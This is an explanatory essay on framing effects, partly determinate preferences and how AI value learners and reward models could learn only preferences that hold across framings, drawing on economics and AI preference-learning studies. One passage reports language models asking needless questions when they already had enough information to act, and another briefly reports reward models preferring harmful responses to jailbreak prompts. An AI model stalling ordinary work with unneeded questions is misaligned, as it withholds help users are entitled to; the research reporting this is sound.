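Like many people, Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first situation and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second. These preferences violate independence, the rule in his own theory of rational choice that people should ignore whatever two options have in common.

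Savage then imagined that the prizes depended on drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. Whichever option he takes, tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 in the first situation and nothing in the second. Only the first 11 tickets therefore matter, and in both situations they offer the same choice between $500,000 on all 11 and $2,500,000 on ten of them with nothing on the other. Savage found that he preferred the $500,000, so he changed his answer in the second situation and said that he had corrected an error.

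Infante and colleagues reply that he could have been just as consistent if he had changed his first answer instead. He decided which answer to change by asking himself what he preferred when the choice was presented in a third way, and they see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

Savage was also defending his own theory, so it would help to know what other people do. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Selecting a rule had consequences, because the experimenters might later use it instead of the person's own choice to determine her payment. The experimenters also offered opposite rules to check that people weren't agreeing with everything. People selected 85% of the standard rules and 10% of the opposite ones.

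The participants then chose between lotteries. When someone's choices broke a rule she had selected, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed her the conflict. She could change her choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither. Many people changed their choices to fit the rule, more often for the standard rules than for the opposite ones. This suggests they saw their original choices as mistakes.

However, Nielsen and Rehbeck had combined the results for six rules. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time and found robust evidence of this pattern for only two. One is transitivity, and the other requires that adding a third option not change how someone ranks the first two. For example, a diner who prefers soup to salad shouldn't switch to salad because pasta is also available. Bayle and colleagues tested the second rule again on 451 new participants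 and confirmed the result, though the effects were smaller.

Bayle and colleagues found no such evidence for independence, the rule that Savage changed his answer to obey. They also mention experiments by Humphrey and Kruse (2024), in which people kept violating independence after hearing Savage's arguments for it. These people may have disagreed with Savage, but Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when they break the more complicated rules, even when someone points it out. So a person who leaves her choice unchanged may be standing by it, or she may not have seen the problem.

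A person who changes her choice may be responding to the experiment itself. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both this method and Humphrey and Kruse's as involving some "education" or "preaching". A participant who has just endorsed a rule and then learns that she broke it may want to look consistent, much as Joe thinks about his waistline in front of the mirror.

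None of the six rules is description invariance, so these experiments can't show which wording misled people in the disease problem. A similar experiment could test this. Researchers could check that people understand both versions, show the versions side by side in random order, let people revise their answers, and ask whether either wording had misled them. A few weeks later, they could pose the problem again in only one wording.

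Suppose nine in ten of the people who had switched between the wordings settled on the certain program, whichever version they read last, and kept to it weeks later. That would be a good reason to think the wording about deaths had misled them, although they might have formed the preference during the experiment. If they instead mostly settled on whatever the last wording favored, their reconsidered answers would also depend on the framing, and the researchers would have no way to choose between them.

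If a woman's answers still depended on the wording after all this questioning, she might have a preference between the two programs that nobody can discover, just as Julius Caesar had a weight on the morning he died that nobody will ever know. She might also have no preference, as Hamlet has no weight because Shakespeare never gave him one. An anti-realist would not have shown that she had no preference, and a developer who recorded 46% as her true probability would have chosen that figure himself.

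## What partly determinate preferences still rule out

Suppose the woman has no preference between the two disease programs. She can still prefer a program that saves 200 people for certain to one that saves 100 for certain, whether the outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. Her preferences would then be partly determinate, which is enough to resist step 4, the claim that there is no earlier preference to discover. But this reply is weak if only a few obvious comparisons are settled.

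### Ties and open comparisons

Being unable to rank two options can look like being indifferent between them, but philosophers tell the two apart with the small-improvement test. Someone offered either of two $20 bills won't care which she gets, but if one comes with an extra dollar, she will take that one. If she can't rank a job as a teacher against a job as a lawyer, an extra dollar of salary makes the teaching job slightly better, but she probably still can't rank the two.

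Write T for the teaching job, T+ for the same job with the extra dollar, and L for the law job. If she were indifferent between T and L, the dollar would have settled the matter:

T+ ≻ T ~ L, so T+ ≻ L

Since she prefers T+ to T but doesn't prefer T+ to L, she was not indifferent between T and L.

The test can go wrong. She may prefer the law job by several thousand dollars without realizing it, so one more dollar for teaching would change nothing. Someone with an exact tie and noisy answers would also seem undecided, because a dollar hardly alters the probabilities in the value learners' choice formula. Larger raises are more informative, because a tie can occur at only one teaching salary. If a recruiter's wording decides her answer across a $10,000 range, she can't be indifferent throughout it. Even then, a strong bias acting on an exact preference could produce the same pattern.

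Asking people to create a tie doesn't reliably work either, as Slovic's experiment with the typists showed.

### Utility functions that have to agree

A single utility function can't represent an open comparison, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Theorists therefore use a set of utility functions and count a preference only where all of them agree:

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) for every u in the set

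If every function gives x and y the same number, the person is indifferent. If some functions give x a higher number and others give y a higher number, the comparison is open.

The woman choosing between two flats is an example. The cheaper flat saves her $200 a month but adds a little over 13 hours of travel. Suppose her attitudes settle that a free hour is worth at least $10 and at most $20 to her, but nothing more exact. Each hourly value w in that range gives a utility function:

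u(flat) = −(monthly rent) − w × (hours of travel)

At $10 an hour, the extra travel costs her about $133, so the cheaper flat is better. At $20 an hour, it costs about $267, so the closer flat is better. The comparison is open, and it would stay open if the cheaper flat's rent fell by another dollar. But if the cheaper flat saved her only $120 a month, every function would rank the closer one higher, and if it saved her $280, every function would rank the cheaper one higher. Anyone who predicted that she would prefer to travel the extra 13 hours to save $120 would be wrong.

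Preferences of this kind are transitive. If every function puts x above y and y above z, every function also puts x above z.

Critics of incomplete preferences raise a different worry. The job-seeker might swap the improved teaching job for the law job, since she ranks neither above the other, and then swap the law job for the original teaching job, losing a dollar overall. But her preferences don't require her to accept both swaps, and she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. The diner with circular preferences has a more serious problem, because she prefers each new dish to the one she is holding.

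### Choices that agree under every frame

The $10 and $20 limits were invented, but economists can find out which comparisons a real person's choices settle by looking for agreement across frames. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe each choice by a menu A and a frame f, such as the order of a list or which option is the default. In their main relation, x ranks above y if the person chooses x over y under every frame.

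In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) independently developed a more demanding version, the unambiguous choice relation, P\*. Under P\*, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the menu or frame.

The two relations can differ. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavor, but takes nothing when there are thirty. If she would also take strawberry when it was the only flavor, Salant and Rubinstein's relation ranks taking the jam above taking nothing. P\* doesn't rank the two, because she once took nothing when the jam was available.

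Agreement across frames is often equivalent to agreement across utility functions. Suppose that any frame can occur with any menu, and that under each frame the person chooses as if maximizing some utility function. Bernheim and Rangel prove that x then ranks above y exactly when every such function gives x a higher value than y.

They don't claim that P\* uncovers what a person really wants. In their view, choices can guide an economist simply because they are choices, so an anti-realist could use P\* too. Treating P\* as evidence of preference requires the further assumption that choices are unlikely to agree across frames unless the person's own attitudes produce the agreement. That is plausible when the frames push in different directions, but not when they share a bias.

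The relation can also leave out preferences that a person has. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person with limited attention considers only the first few options that catch her eye and picks the one she likes best. An option she likes better than another ranks above it only if it also catches her eye sooner. If her favorite is easy to overlook, it doesn't rank above any option she notices sooner, even though she definitely prefers it.

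### Why the relation never runs in a circle

Suppose that under P\* curry ranks above pasta, pasta above salad, and salad above curry, and that the diner's menu has all three. She won't choose pasta because curry is available, salad because pasta is available, or curry because salad is available. So she chooses nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she chooses something from every menu. The same reasoning rules out longer cycles, so P\* is acyclic.

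The proof also needs data on a menu that contains every option in the circle. Bernheim and Rangel assume that the data include every finite menu under at least one frame. If an experimenter offers only pairs, the diner might choose curry over pasta, pasta over salad and salad over curry, and the relation would run in a circle. If he then offers all three dishes and she takes curry, she has chosen it with salad available, so salad no longer ranks above curry. Curry still ranks above pasta and pasta above salad, but neither curry nor salad ranks above the other, so P\* is not always transitive.

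Acyclicity guarantees that every finite menu contains at least one dish that no other dish beats. But it is not evidence that anybody has preferences, because the proof works for any pattern of choices. Even a diner who chose every meal by rolling dice would satisfy it. Over enough meals she would choose every dish from every menu, so none would rank above another. Evidence of preference has to come from how many comparisons stay settled when they could easily have become unsettled.

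### Four dishes on three menus

A restaurant prints the same four dishes on three menus. One lists curry first, another lists pasta first, and the third has photographs. A diner ranks the dishes as follows:

- curry first: curry, pasta, salad, soup
- pasta first: pasta, curry, salad, soup
- photographs: curry, pasta, salad, soup

Only the order of curry and pasta changes from menu to menu, so five of the six comparisons among the four dishes are settled. Neither salad nor soup can be her best meal, because curry and pasta rank above both on every menu. Of the 24 ways to rank four dishes without ties, only two fit the five settled comparisons.

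The result depends heavily on the third menu. Suppose the photographs change her ranking more:

| Her ranking on the menu with photographs | Comparisons settled | Dishes that drop out | Rankings ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| curry, pasta, salad, soup | 5 of 6 | salad and soup | 22 of 24 |
| salad, curry, pasta, soup | 3 of 6 | soup | 18 of 24 |
| soup, salad, pasta, curry | none | none | none |

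In the last row, her reversed ranking on one menu is enough to eliminate every comparison. A hundred more menus on which she put curry first would not restore any of them.

Her choices can follow a pattern even when the relation is empty. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who gives each option a fixed weight, multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that option, and chooses the option with the highest product. If curry has a weight of 10 and soup has a weight of 1, eleven advertisements for soup outweigh one for curry. With enough advertising any dish can win, so no dish ranks above another. But an observer who counted the advertisements could work out that curry's weight is ten times soup's.

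Another of their characters chooses the best option when he is in a good mood and the worst when he is in a bad mood. No option ranks above another for him either, but he never picks the middle option of three. In both cases, an observer who records the frames can learn much more than the relation contains.

### A price somewhere in a range

How much someone would pay for something can also be partly determinate. Suppose the most a student would pay for a cordless keyboard varies from $16 to $56, depending on which number an experimenter mentions first. These were the average offers of students with low and high social security numbers. Whatever the number, she would buy the keyboard at $10 and refuse it at $60. At $30 she has no determinate preference between buying and not buying, and cutting the price to $29 doesn't give her one.

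Bernheim and Rangel model such a person with a utility function whose weight on the product moves between a lower and an upper limit. For a single keyboard it comes to:

u = money + d if she has the keyboard, where d lies between $16 and $56

Two figures, $16 and $56, bound what the keyboard is worth to her. If someone takes it away and pays her more than $56, she is better off under every value of d, and if they pay her less than $16, she is worse off under every value. As the range narrows, the two figures approach the single price of standard theory. A range from $30 to $34 leaves only the prices between those figures open, whereas a range from $0 to $200 would leave open almost any price a shop might charge.

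A person's preference between two products can be settled even when the ranges of prices she would pay for them overlap. Say the student would pay $16 for the keyboard and $9 for a trackball after a low number, and $56 and $26 after a high one. If she would also pay more for the keyboard after every other number, she prefers it throughout. The ranges alone don't show this, because they overlap between $16 and $26. An economist has to compare the prices she would pay after the same number.

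### When each person answers only once

All these methods require the same person to choose under several frames, but companies and governments often observe each person only once. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what they can still learn about a group.

Suppose a company assigns customers at random to one of two defaults. When option A is the default, 80% end up with A, and when option B is the default, 50% end up with A. Assume that no one rejects an option because it is the default. Then the 50% who choose A when B is the default would also choose A if it were the default, so half of all customers choose A regardless. The 20% who choose B when A is the default would likewise choose B regardless. The remaining 30% go along with whichever default they get.

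Of the 70% who choose consistently, about 71% (50/70) choose A. Goldin and Reck assume that consistent people choose what they prefer, and that everyone strictly prefers one option to the other. The 30% who follow the default might all prefer B, all prefer A, or be divided, so between 50% and 80% of customers prefer A.

This range assumes that every customer prefers either A or B, and that only the split between them is unknown. If the 30% have no preference, there is no unknown split, because 50% of customers prefer A, 20% prefer B and 30% prefer neither. The share who prefer A is still at the bottom of the range, but it would be badly wrong to conclude that the other 50% prefer B. Goldin and Reck note that for someone who thinks inconsistent people lack relevant preferences, the analysis ends with the consistent ones.

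The assumption that defaults only pull people toward the preselected option also matters, because some customers may distrust the company and reject whatever it preselects. In the most extreme case that fits the figures, 30% choose A under both defaults, 50% follow the default, 20% defy it, and nobody chooses B under both. Then 80% (30% + 50%) choose A when it is the default, and 50% (30% + 20%) choose it when B is. If the followers and defiers all prefer B, only 30% of customers prefer A, although at least half chose it under each default. Without the assumption about defaults, the share who prefer A could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

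People who choose consistently can be mistaken, too. Goldin and Reck describe people who give too much weight to immediate rewards. Some would choose a smaller payment now over a larger one later, even though they prefer the larger one. They would do this whichever option was the default, so varying the default would not expose the mistake.

People who follow the default may also have different tastes from those who don't. Using data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were more likely to prefer enrolling. Treating employees who chose the same option whatever the default as typical would therefore have understated how many preferred to enroll. But this finding assumes, among other things, that the employees swayed by the default had preferences to begin with.

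### Whether the relation is too coarse to use

Someone can accept all this and still doubt that the settled comparisons are useful. Bernheim and Rangel admit that their relation may be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict badly, and their treatment of impatience shows how coarse it can be.

Suppose a woman gives enjoyment today full weight and enjoyment on any later day 95% of that weight. She can have 10 points of enjoyment today or a larger number in 30 days. If she has to decide once and for all, she waits for anything above 10/0.95, or about 10.5 points.

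If she can give in along the way, the result is different. The day before the reward arrives, she would take slightly more than 95% of it rather than wait. The day before that, she expects to give in tomorrow, so she would take slightly more than 95% of 95%, and so on. Over 30 days, the amount she would accept falls to about 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of the full reward. Bernheim and Rangel treat each way of arranging her decisions as a separate condition of choice, much like a frame. Waiting therefore ranks above taking the 10 points only if the reward is more than about 47 points. With a delay of a year, the reward would have to exceed a billion points. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the relation may help with brief procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

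There are also more gaps when several people are involved. Suppose a student owns the keyboard and values it at anything from $16 to $56, while a friend values it at exactly $30. No sale makes both better off under every frame, because the student would need more than $56 and the friend would pay less than $30. If the friend owned the keyboard instead, no sale to the student would make both better off under every frame either. An economist who looks only for unanimous improvements therefore has to approve of whichever arrangement already exists. If the student valued the keyboard at exactly $40, the economist could say that the student should have it.

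The economist Michael Mandler called this kind of difficulty a "policy paralysis problem" in the title of a 2006 paper. He showed that incomplete preferences can greatly enlarge the set of outcomes in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Bernheim and Rangel reply that this set shrinks towards the standard one as inconsistencies become smaller. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, which defends the same approach, adds that people's choices usually show a good deal of coherence under useful theories of behavior.

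That reply depends on how large the inconsistencies are, which mathematics can't determine. The experiments suggest that the preference relation will be coarsest for close trade-offs, such as those between better odds and bigger prizes.

Sugden drew a more radical conclusion in 2004, proposing to judge economies by the opportunities they give people rather than by how well they satisfy preferences. This might be a better way to judge a market, but it doesn't show that the student has no preference between a keyboard at $10 and no keyboard. Her preferences are too coarse to rank every pair of options, but that is no reason to discard the rankings she does have.

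### Settling more by discarding frames

An economist who wants a more informative relation can discard frames, because any comparison that holds under every frame still holds when some are removed. In the restaurant, if the photographs reverse the diner's ranking, discarding the menu with photographs restores five of the six comparisons. Also discarding the menu that lists pasta first settles the sixth. The diner's ranking is then complete, but only because someone chose which one menu to rely on.

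Bernheim and Rangel prove that such decisions are unavoidable. Any other relation that never ranks another option on a menu above one the person would choose from it is coarser than P\*, so an economist who wants to settle more comparisons has to overrule some of the person's choices.

They think this is justified when she misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, step off the kerb and get hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit, since they would have waited if they had noticed the car. Here an economist can use evidence about what people saw or knew without deciding what they ought to want.

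Other reasons for discarding frames are weaker. For the impatient woman, one could count only decisions she makes once and for all, on the grounds that they reflect a single coherent point of view. That would lower the reward she needs from 47 points to about 10.5. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that any choice is coherent on its own, and they have no general rule for how many choices a coherent set must include. Keeping only simple choices between pairs raises a different problem, because without larger menus the relation may be circular.

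One could also ask the diner which menu she trusts, but her answer, like Joe's view of his true self, might depend on how she was asked. Asking her which way of asking she trusts would raise the same problem.

One problem with going with the majority of frames is that there is no natural way to count them. The restaurant could print fifty more menus with photographs, each in a slightly different font, and whatever diners choose from menus with photographs would become the majority choice. Another problem is that a rare frame may be the most helpful. If only one menu in a hundred mentions that the curry contains peanuts, a diner with a peanut allergy will order the curry from the other 99.

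## Learning only the preferences that hold across framings

If a diner's ranking of curry and pasta depends on the menu, an economist can leave the comparison open, but an assistant ordering her lunch has to act. People who reject step 5 of the argument think the assistant can do so without a complete ranking. In their view, it needs only the rankings that hold under every frame and a sensible way to behave when there aren't any.

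### Booking a train

The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the person to compare the same options under several frames.
2. Keep each ranking that comes out the same under all of them.
3. Record every other comparison as open.
4. Act if the kept rankings settle what to do. If they don't, ask her, offer her a choice or hold back.

Suppose an assistant has to book one of three trains for a woman:

| Train | Price | Journey | Changes |
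|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $90 | 3 hours | none |
| Stopping | $95 | 4 hours | none |
| Budget | $40 | 5 hours | two |

When a question mentions price first, she ranks the budget train highest, then the direct train, then the stopping train. When it mentions changes first, she ranks the direct train highest, then the stopping train, then the budget train. Only her preference for the direct train over the stopping train holds both times, which makes sense, since the direct train is cheaper and faster.

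The assistant therefore drops the stopping train and shows her the other two. If the budget train sells out, it books the direct train without asking. If she doesn't reply, it doesn't buy a ticket she can't return.

Her reply may not reveal a lasting preference, because the assistant's message also framed the choice. But she has told the assistant which train to book today, which is all it needs to know.

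### Booking by the average answer

Suppose a learner has a log of her answers, in which 60% of the questions mentioned price first, but the log doesn't record the wording. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of unrecorded influence hidden context. They prove that if the data cover all pairs equally, standard preference learning ranks the options by Borda count, a rule from voting that here scores each option by the average probability that people choose it over the alternatives.

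If the log covers only the direct and budget trains, the budget train wins 60% of the time and the learner books it. If the log also covers the stopping train, the averages are:

- direct: beats budget 40% of the time and stopping 100%, for an average of 70%
- budget: beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 60%
- stopping: beats budget 40% of the time and direct never, for an average of 20%

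The learner now books the direct train, although her answers about the direct and budget trains haven't changed. The learner switched because of another train, which she never picks over the direct one.

The average still puts the direct train above the stopping train. An option that ranks above another under every frame has the higher Borda count, so averaging preserves robust preferences. But it also ranks options she has no settled preference between, and that ranking depends on how often each wording appeared and which other trains were in the log.

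Collecting more answers doesn't solve this. *LLMAdBench* (2026) describes a study of where people prefer advertisements in chatbot responses. The researchers repeatedly split the answers into random halves and compared the average preferences in each. Reliability was 0.975 for labeled advertisements and 0.966 for unlabeled ones, so the averages were highly reproducible within each condition. But random halves of the train log would agree too, since price would come first in about 60% of the questions in each.

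### Allowing for slips

People also make slips, and a strict rule would mistake these for framing effects. Suppose the woman gives the answer she prefers 87% of the time, whatever the frame. If the learner asks her once under each of four frames, all four answers will agree only about 57% of the time, so it would record more than two fifths of her real preferences as open. Asking three times under each frame and taking the majority raises agreement across the frames to about 83%, but takes 12 questions per comparison.

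Ghafouri and colleagues suggest cheaper checks for chatbot ratings. Developers could repeat 5 to 8% of each rater's items, and show different raters different wordings of another 10 to 15% of items. This would show which items are sensitive to wording, but not which raters are.

Another shortcut is to ask how strongly people prefer an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days. They favored the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The researchers then used only the strong preferences to test their models. However, more than a quarter of the strong preferences didn't reappear, and although repeating a comparison can detect noise, it can't show how the wording affects people's choices.

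### Knowing when to ask

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule for the last step. For each set of preferences the person might have, the system lists the acceptable actions. If one action is on every list, the system takes it. If every list has at least one action but no action is on all of them, the system asks the question that would decide between the lists. If no action meets the person's requirements, learning more about her preferences won't help, so the system suggests the smallest change to those requirements.

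With all three trains running, the woman's two possible rankings put different trains first, so the assistant should ask her. Without the budget train, both rankings put the direct train first, so the assistant should book it. If she insists on arriving within two hours, the assistant should tell her no train can do that and propose a later arrival.

Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 tasks, such as choosing an apartment or scheduling a meeting. GPT-6 Astra correctly chose whether to act, ask or suggest a change 92.57% of the time, but 303 of its 321 errors came on tasks where it already had enough information to act. So did 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. In a further experiment, Astra got both decisions right in 76.67% of matched pairs, which rose to 98.33% when it was told what an answer should contain. So unclear instructions probably caused many of the unnecessary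 questions.

These tasks also gave the models the set of possible preferences. A value learner would have to work out that set from people's answers, which is harder.

The learner also has to choose its questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had robots ask about the features of a task that a person's earlier teaching had left unclear, and explain what to pay attention to. In a user study, both asking about these features and giving explanations helped the robot learn what people wanted. But an explanation also frames the question. Telling the woman to think about changing trains might push her towards the direct train, so a learner seeking robust preferences would need to vary its explanations as well.

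### Learning from contradictions

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that any reward function fits a person's behaviour, made an early proposal that assumes people will give contradictory answers. He suggested that an AI estimate how someone would respond to what he called one-step hypotheticals, which are brief events, such as a friend's question or an email, that make her judge an issue she hasn't considered before. For instance, she might hear that explorers have found a living Neanderthal tribe and have to decide whether its members should have human rights.

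The AI would consider many such events that could happen within, say, a week. It would estimate her reaction to each as if it came first, so that earlier questions would not have changed her views. It would have to predict these reactions rather than test them, since only one question can come first.

Armstrong expected people to contradict themselves depending on how and when they were asked these questions, more often than with familiar questions. Asked whether the hypotheticals would reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, he said they would do a bit of both. But he didn't expect random answers, and thought the pattern of contradictions would be informative.

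In the train log, a learner that keeps only robust preferences discards everything the woman said about the budget train. A learner that also records the wording can detect that she favors whichever train does better on the feature mentioned first. It still can't determine which train she prefers, but it has a reason to show her the price and the number of changes together.

But her answers are hard to predict. One could ask a language model to play her under each frame, but language models have framing effects of their own. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that nine open models could be accurate on individual versions of a question without being reliable across versions. In *Framing Matters* (2026), adding instructions to the prompt made some models less sensitive to framing, but not reliably across models and types of framing. A contradiction in the simulated woman's answers might therefore come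 from the model.

### What chatbot ratings show

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar contradictions in two sets of ratings used in research on chatbots. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (extremely harmful).

To find near-duplicates, the researchers used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They then checked whether the same person had given both texts similar scores. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points:

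| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These totals make people look more inconsistent than they were. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses as well as identical prompts. In the others, the rater may have noticed that one response was better.

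All 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. For example, the embeddings matched a question about how a school records grades with a broader one about the personal details it keeps. Based on the percentages for each group, in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons the rater scored the request the researchers thought was more harmful over 15 points higher, as they expected.

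The remaining three pairs are more relevant to framing, because the researchers judged that both requests in each pair asked for the same thing. The two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of the 281 comparisons and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

When the requests differed in harm, 7.9% of comparisons were in the wrong order by more than 15 points and 27.0% were in the right order by more than 15 points. In the other 65.1%, the gap was 15 points or less. (These categories use the appendix's definitions, because the main text's definitions differ and don't fit the totals.) So raters seldom clearly reversed the expected order, but in most comparisons they didn't clearly follow it either.

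Each person scored each version only once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of framing from noise. In two of the three equivalent pairs, the average score differed between versions by only 0.0 and 1.1 points. In the reactor pair it differed by 14.9 points, which looks more like an effect of the wording.

Even that difference may not be a framing effect. To build PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them. Two similar requests may therefore be versions that the model wrote to differ in harm, and some raters may have been responding to that difference.

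The inconsistent share also depends on the 15-point threshold. When Ghafouri and colleagues used a stricter threshold, twice the standard deviation of each rater's own score differences, on a larger pool of pairs, the share fell from 54% to 21% in PRISM and from 37% to 15% in PluriHarms.

### Sorting the inconsistent ratings

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had given different scores to the same response from the same chatbot. The researchers sorted these into their four categories:

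| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | a friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | a reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | a reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

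They had selected all 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also categorized the cases partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They thought nobody could have one about greetings and thanks, so unsurprisingly they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

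The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 had no stable score for it. But she might still prefer a friendly greeting to a rude one every time, just as nearly all the students ranked the keyboard above the trackball whatever prices they named. Testing whether that preference is robust would require showing her both greetings under several frames.

### Reward models that show their doubts

A reward model, the part of a chatbot's training that learns from people's ratings, usually gives each response a single score. It therefore has no way to distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that people love under one frame and hate under another. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the model instead gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,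 and the probability that someone chooses response a over response b is:

P(a chosen over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ converts a distance measured in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the two means are 2 and 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, people choose the first response about 92% of the time. If both are 3, they choose it only about 59% of the time. Standard deviations this large are a sign to developers that something unrecorded may be affecting the answers.

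The researchers tested the method on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They hid which question each rater had answered, and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the responses rather than from hidden context. This share was 89% for a model trained only on the helpfulness data and 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness data, but 53% for one trained on both. The lower share for the combined data shows that the method detected the hidden question.

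A cautious system can judge each response by the low end of its range of possible scores. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of the jailbreaks. A distributional model that judged each response by its 1st percentile did so for 13.4%, and was almost as good at recognizing helpful responses to ordinary prompts. Without the cautious rule, the distributional model preferred the harmful response for 32.1%, so the improvement came from treating uncertain cases differently, which the cross-frame procedure also aims to do.

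But a wide range doesn't show whether people disagree with one another, respond to the wording or make careless mistakes. The method also describes each option separately, so it can't record that two scores rise and fall together, as the students' prices for the keyboard and the trackball did.

Newer work on reward models mostly deals with a different kind of robustness. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to detect and reduce cases where a model reverses its ranking after someone edits the responses without changing their substance. Its definition assumes that people's ranking stays the same after the edit. A model could pass this test even if it learned from raters who were all asked the same slanted question.

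### When the question is contested

Robust preferences may be rarest on the moral questions where developers most want guidance. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw the same pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, while the researchers changed the order of the patients and of the facts about them.

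In the larger study, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. Three of the repeated pairs were easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second 10, and the first was better off or equal in every other respect that seemed likely to matter. People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on these pairs. The other three pairs divided the participants. In one, the first patient would gain 25 years, while the second would gain 20 but had waited longer. People made their usual choice 86 to 88% of the time on these three pairs. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs, so a rule requiring perfect agreement would leave nearly everyone with at least one comparison open.

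Still, most people were far from choosing at random. Each pair appeared twice a session, and the measure is the share of choices that went to whichever patient a person picked more often, so someone who flipped a coin 20 times would score about 59%. The public can be divided on a question even when most individuals usually give the same answer each time they see it.

Boerstler and colleagues also found that people changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested they gave the two patients similar priority. On the contested pairs, people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice. A learner could therefore treat a slow answer as a reason to ask again. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that response times can help a model identify the rewards behind people's choices.

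Some comparisons will remain unresolved, so the procedure will give less guidance than developers want. Averaging a person's conflicting answers produces a number that looks like guidance but adds no information about what she prefers. A hospital that still has to give the kidney to somebody can use a published rule, such as waiting time or a lottery, without claiming that the rule follows from her preferences.

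### Which wordings ask the same thing

The procedure also requires someone to decide which frames present the same options, and this decision can depend on values. When one of two questions about self-injury included the asker's wish to avoid the risks, Ghafouri and colleagues counted this as a real difference in harm. But they treated the phrase "without exploiting them", which appeared in one of two questions about finding weaknesses in software, as mere wording. Someone who thinks a harmless purpose always matters would sort the second pair differently. The researchers acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree and that one researcher judged all seven pairs.

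Tversky and Kahneman's test offers a partial answer. Developers can show a rater both versions and ask whether she sees any difference that matters. If she does, they should treat the versions as separate questions for her, even if they see no difference themselves. The rater then helps decide which differences matter, though the developers' judgment still plays a part because her answer may depend on how they ask.

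A learner that averages across wordings also depends on a judgment about which ones are equivalent. It treats them all as equivalent without anyone having checked. Under the cross-frame procedure, developers can publish their list of frames, and critics can add or remove some and see which rankings still hold.

If developers wrongly list two different questions as equivalent, the learner may discard a real preference and ask an unnecessary question. If they leave out a wording that would have changed people's answers, the learner may act on a preference that depends on the framing. When acting wrongly would do serious harm, it makes sense to include the doubtful wordings.

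### Biases that every frame shares

People may give the same answer under every frame because they make the same mistake each time. Suppose raters favor confident medical advice whether they choose between two answers, score them separately or see them in reverse order. If the confident answer is wrong, the procedure will still record a robust preference for it. Ghafouri and colleagues give another example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her answers are consistent, but they may not measure what the developers intended.

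Developers need frames that differ in ways likely to expose this mistake, since more rewordings of the same question won't help. They could have a doctor mark the errors in both answers, or ask patients again after they have tried the advice. These change what people know as well as how the question is worded, so a changed choice might reflect better information, which would be a good reason to give the later choice more weight.

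A simpler check is to ask raters for the worse response as well as the better one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models' scores for "best" aren't simply the reverse of their scores for "worst", and suggests that asking raters only for the better response may make the models less sensitive to harmful ones.

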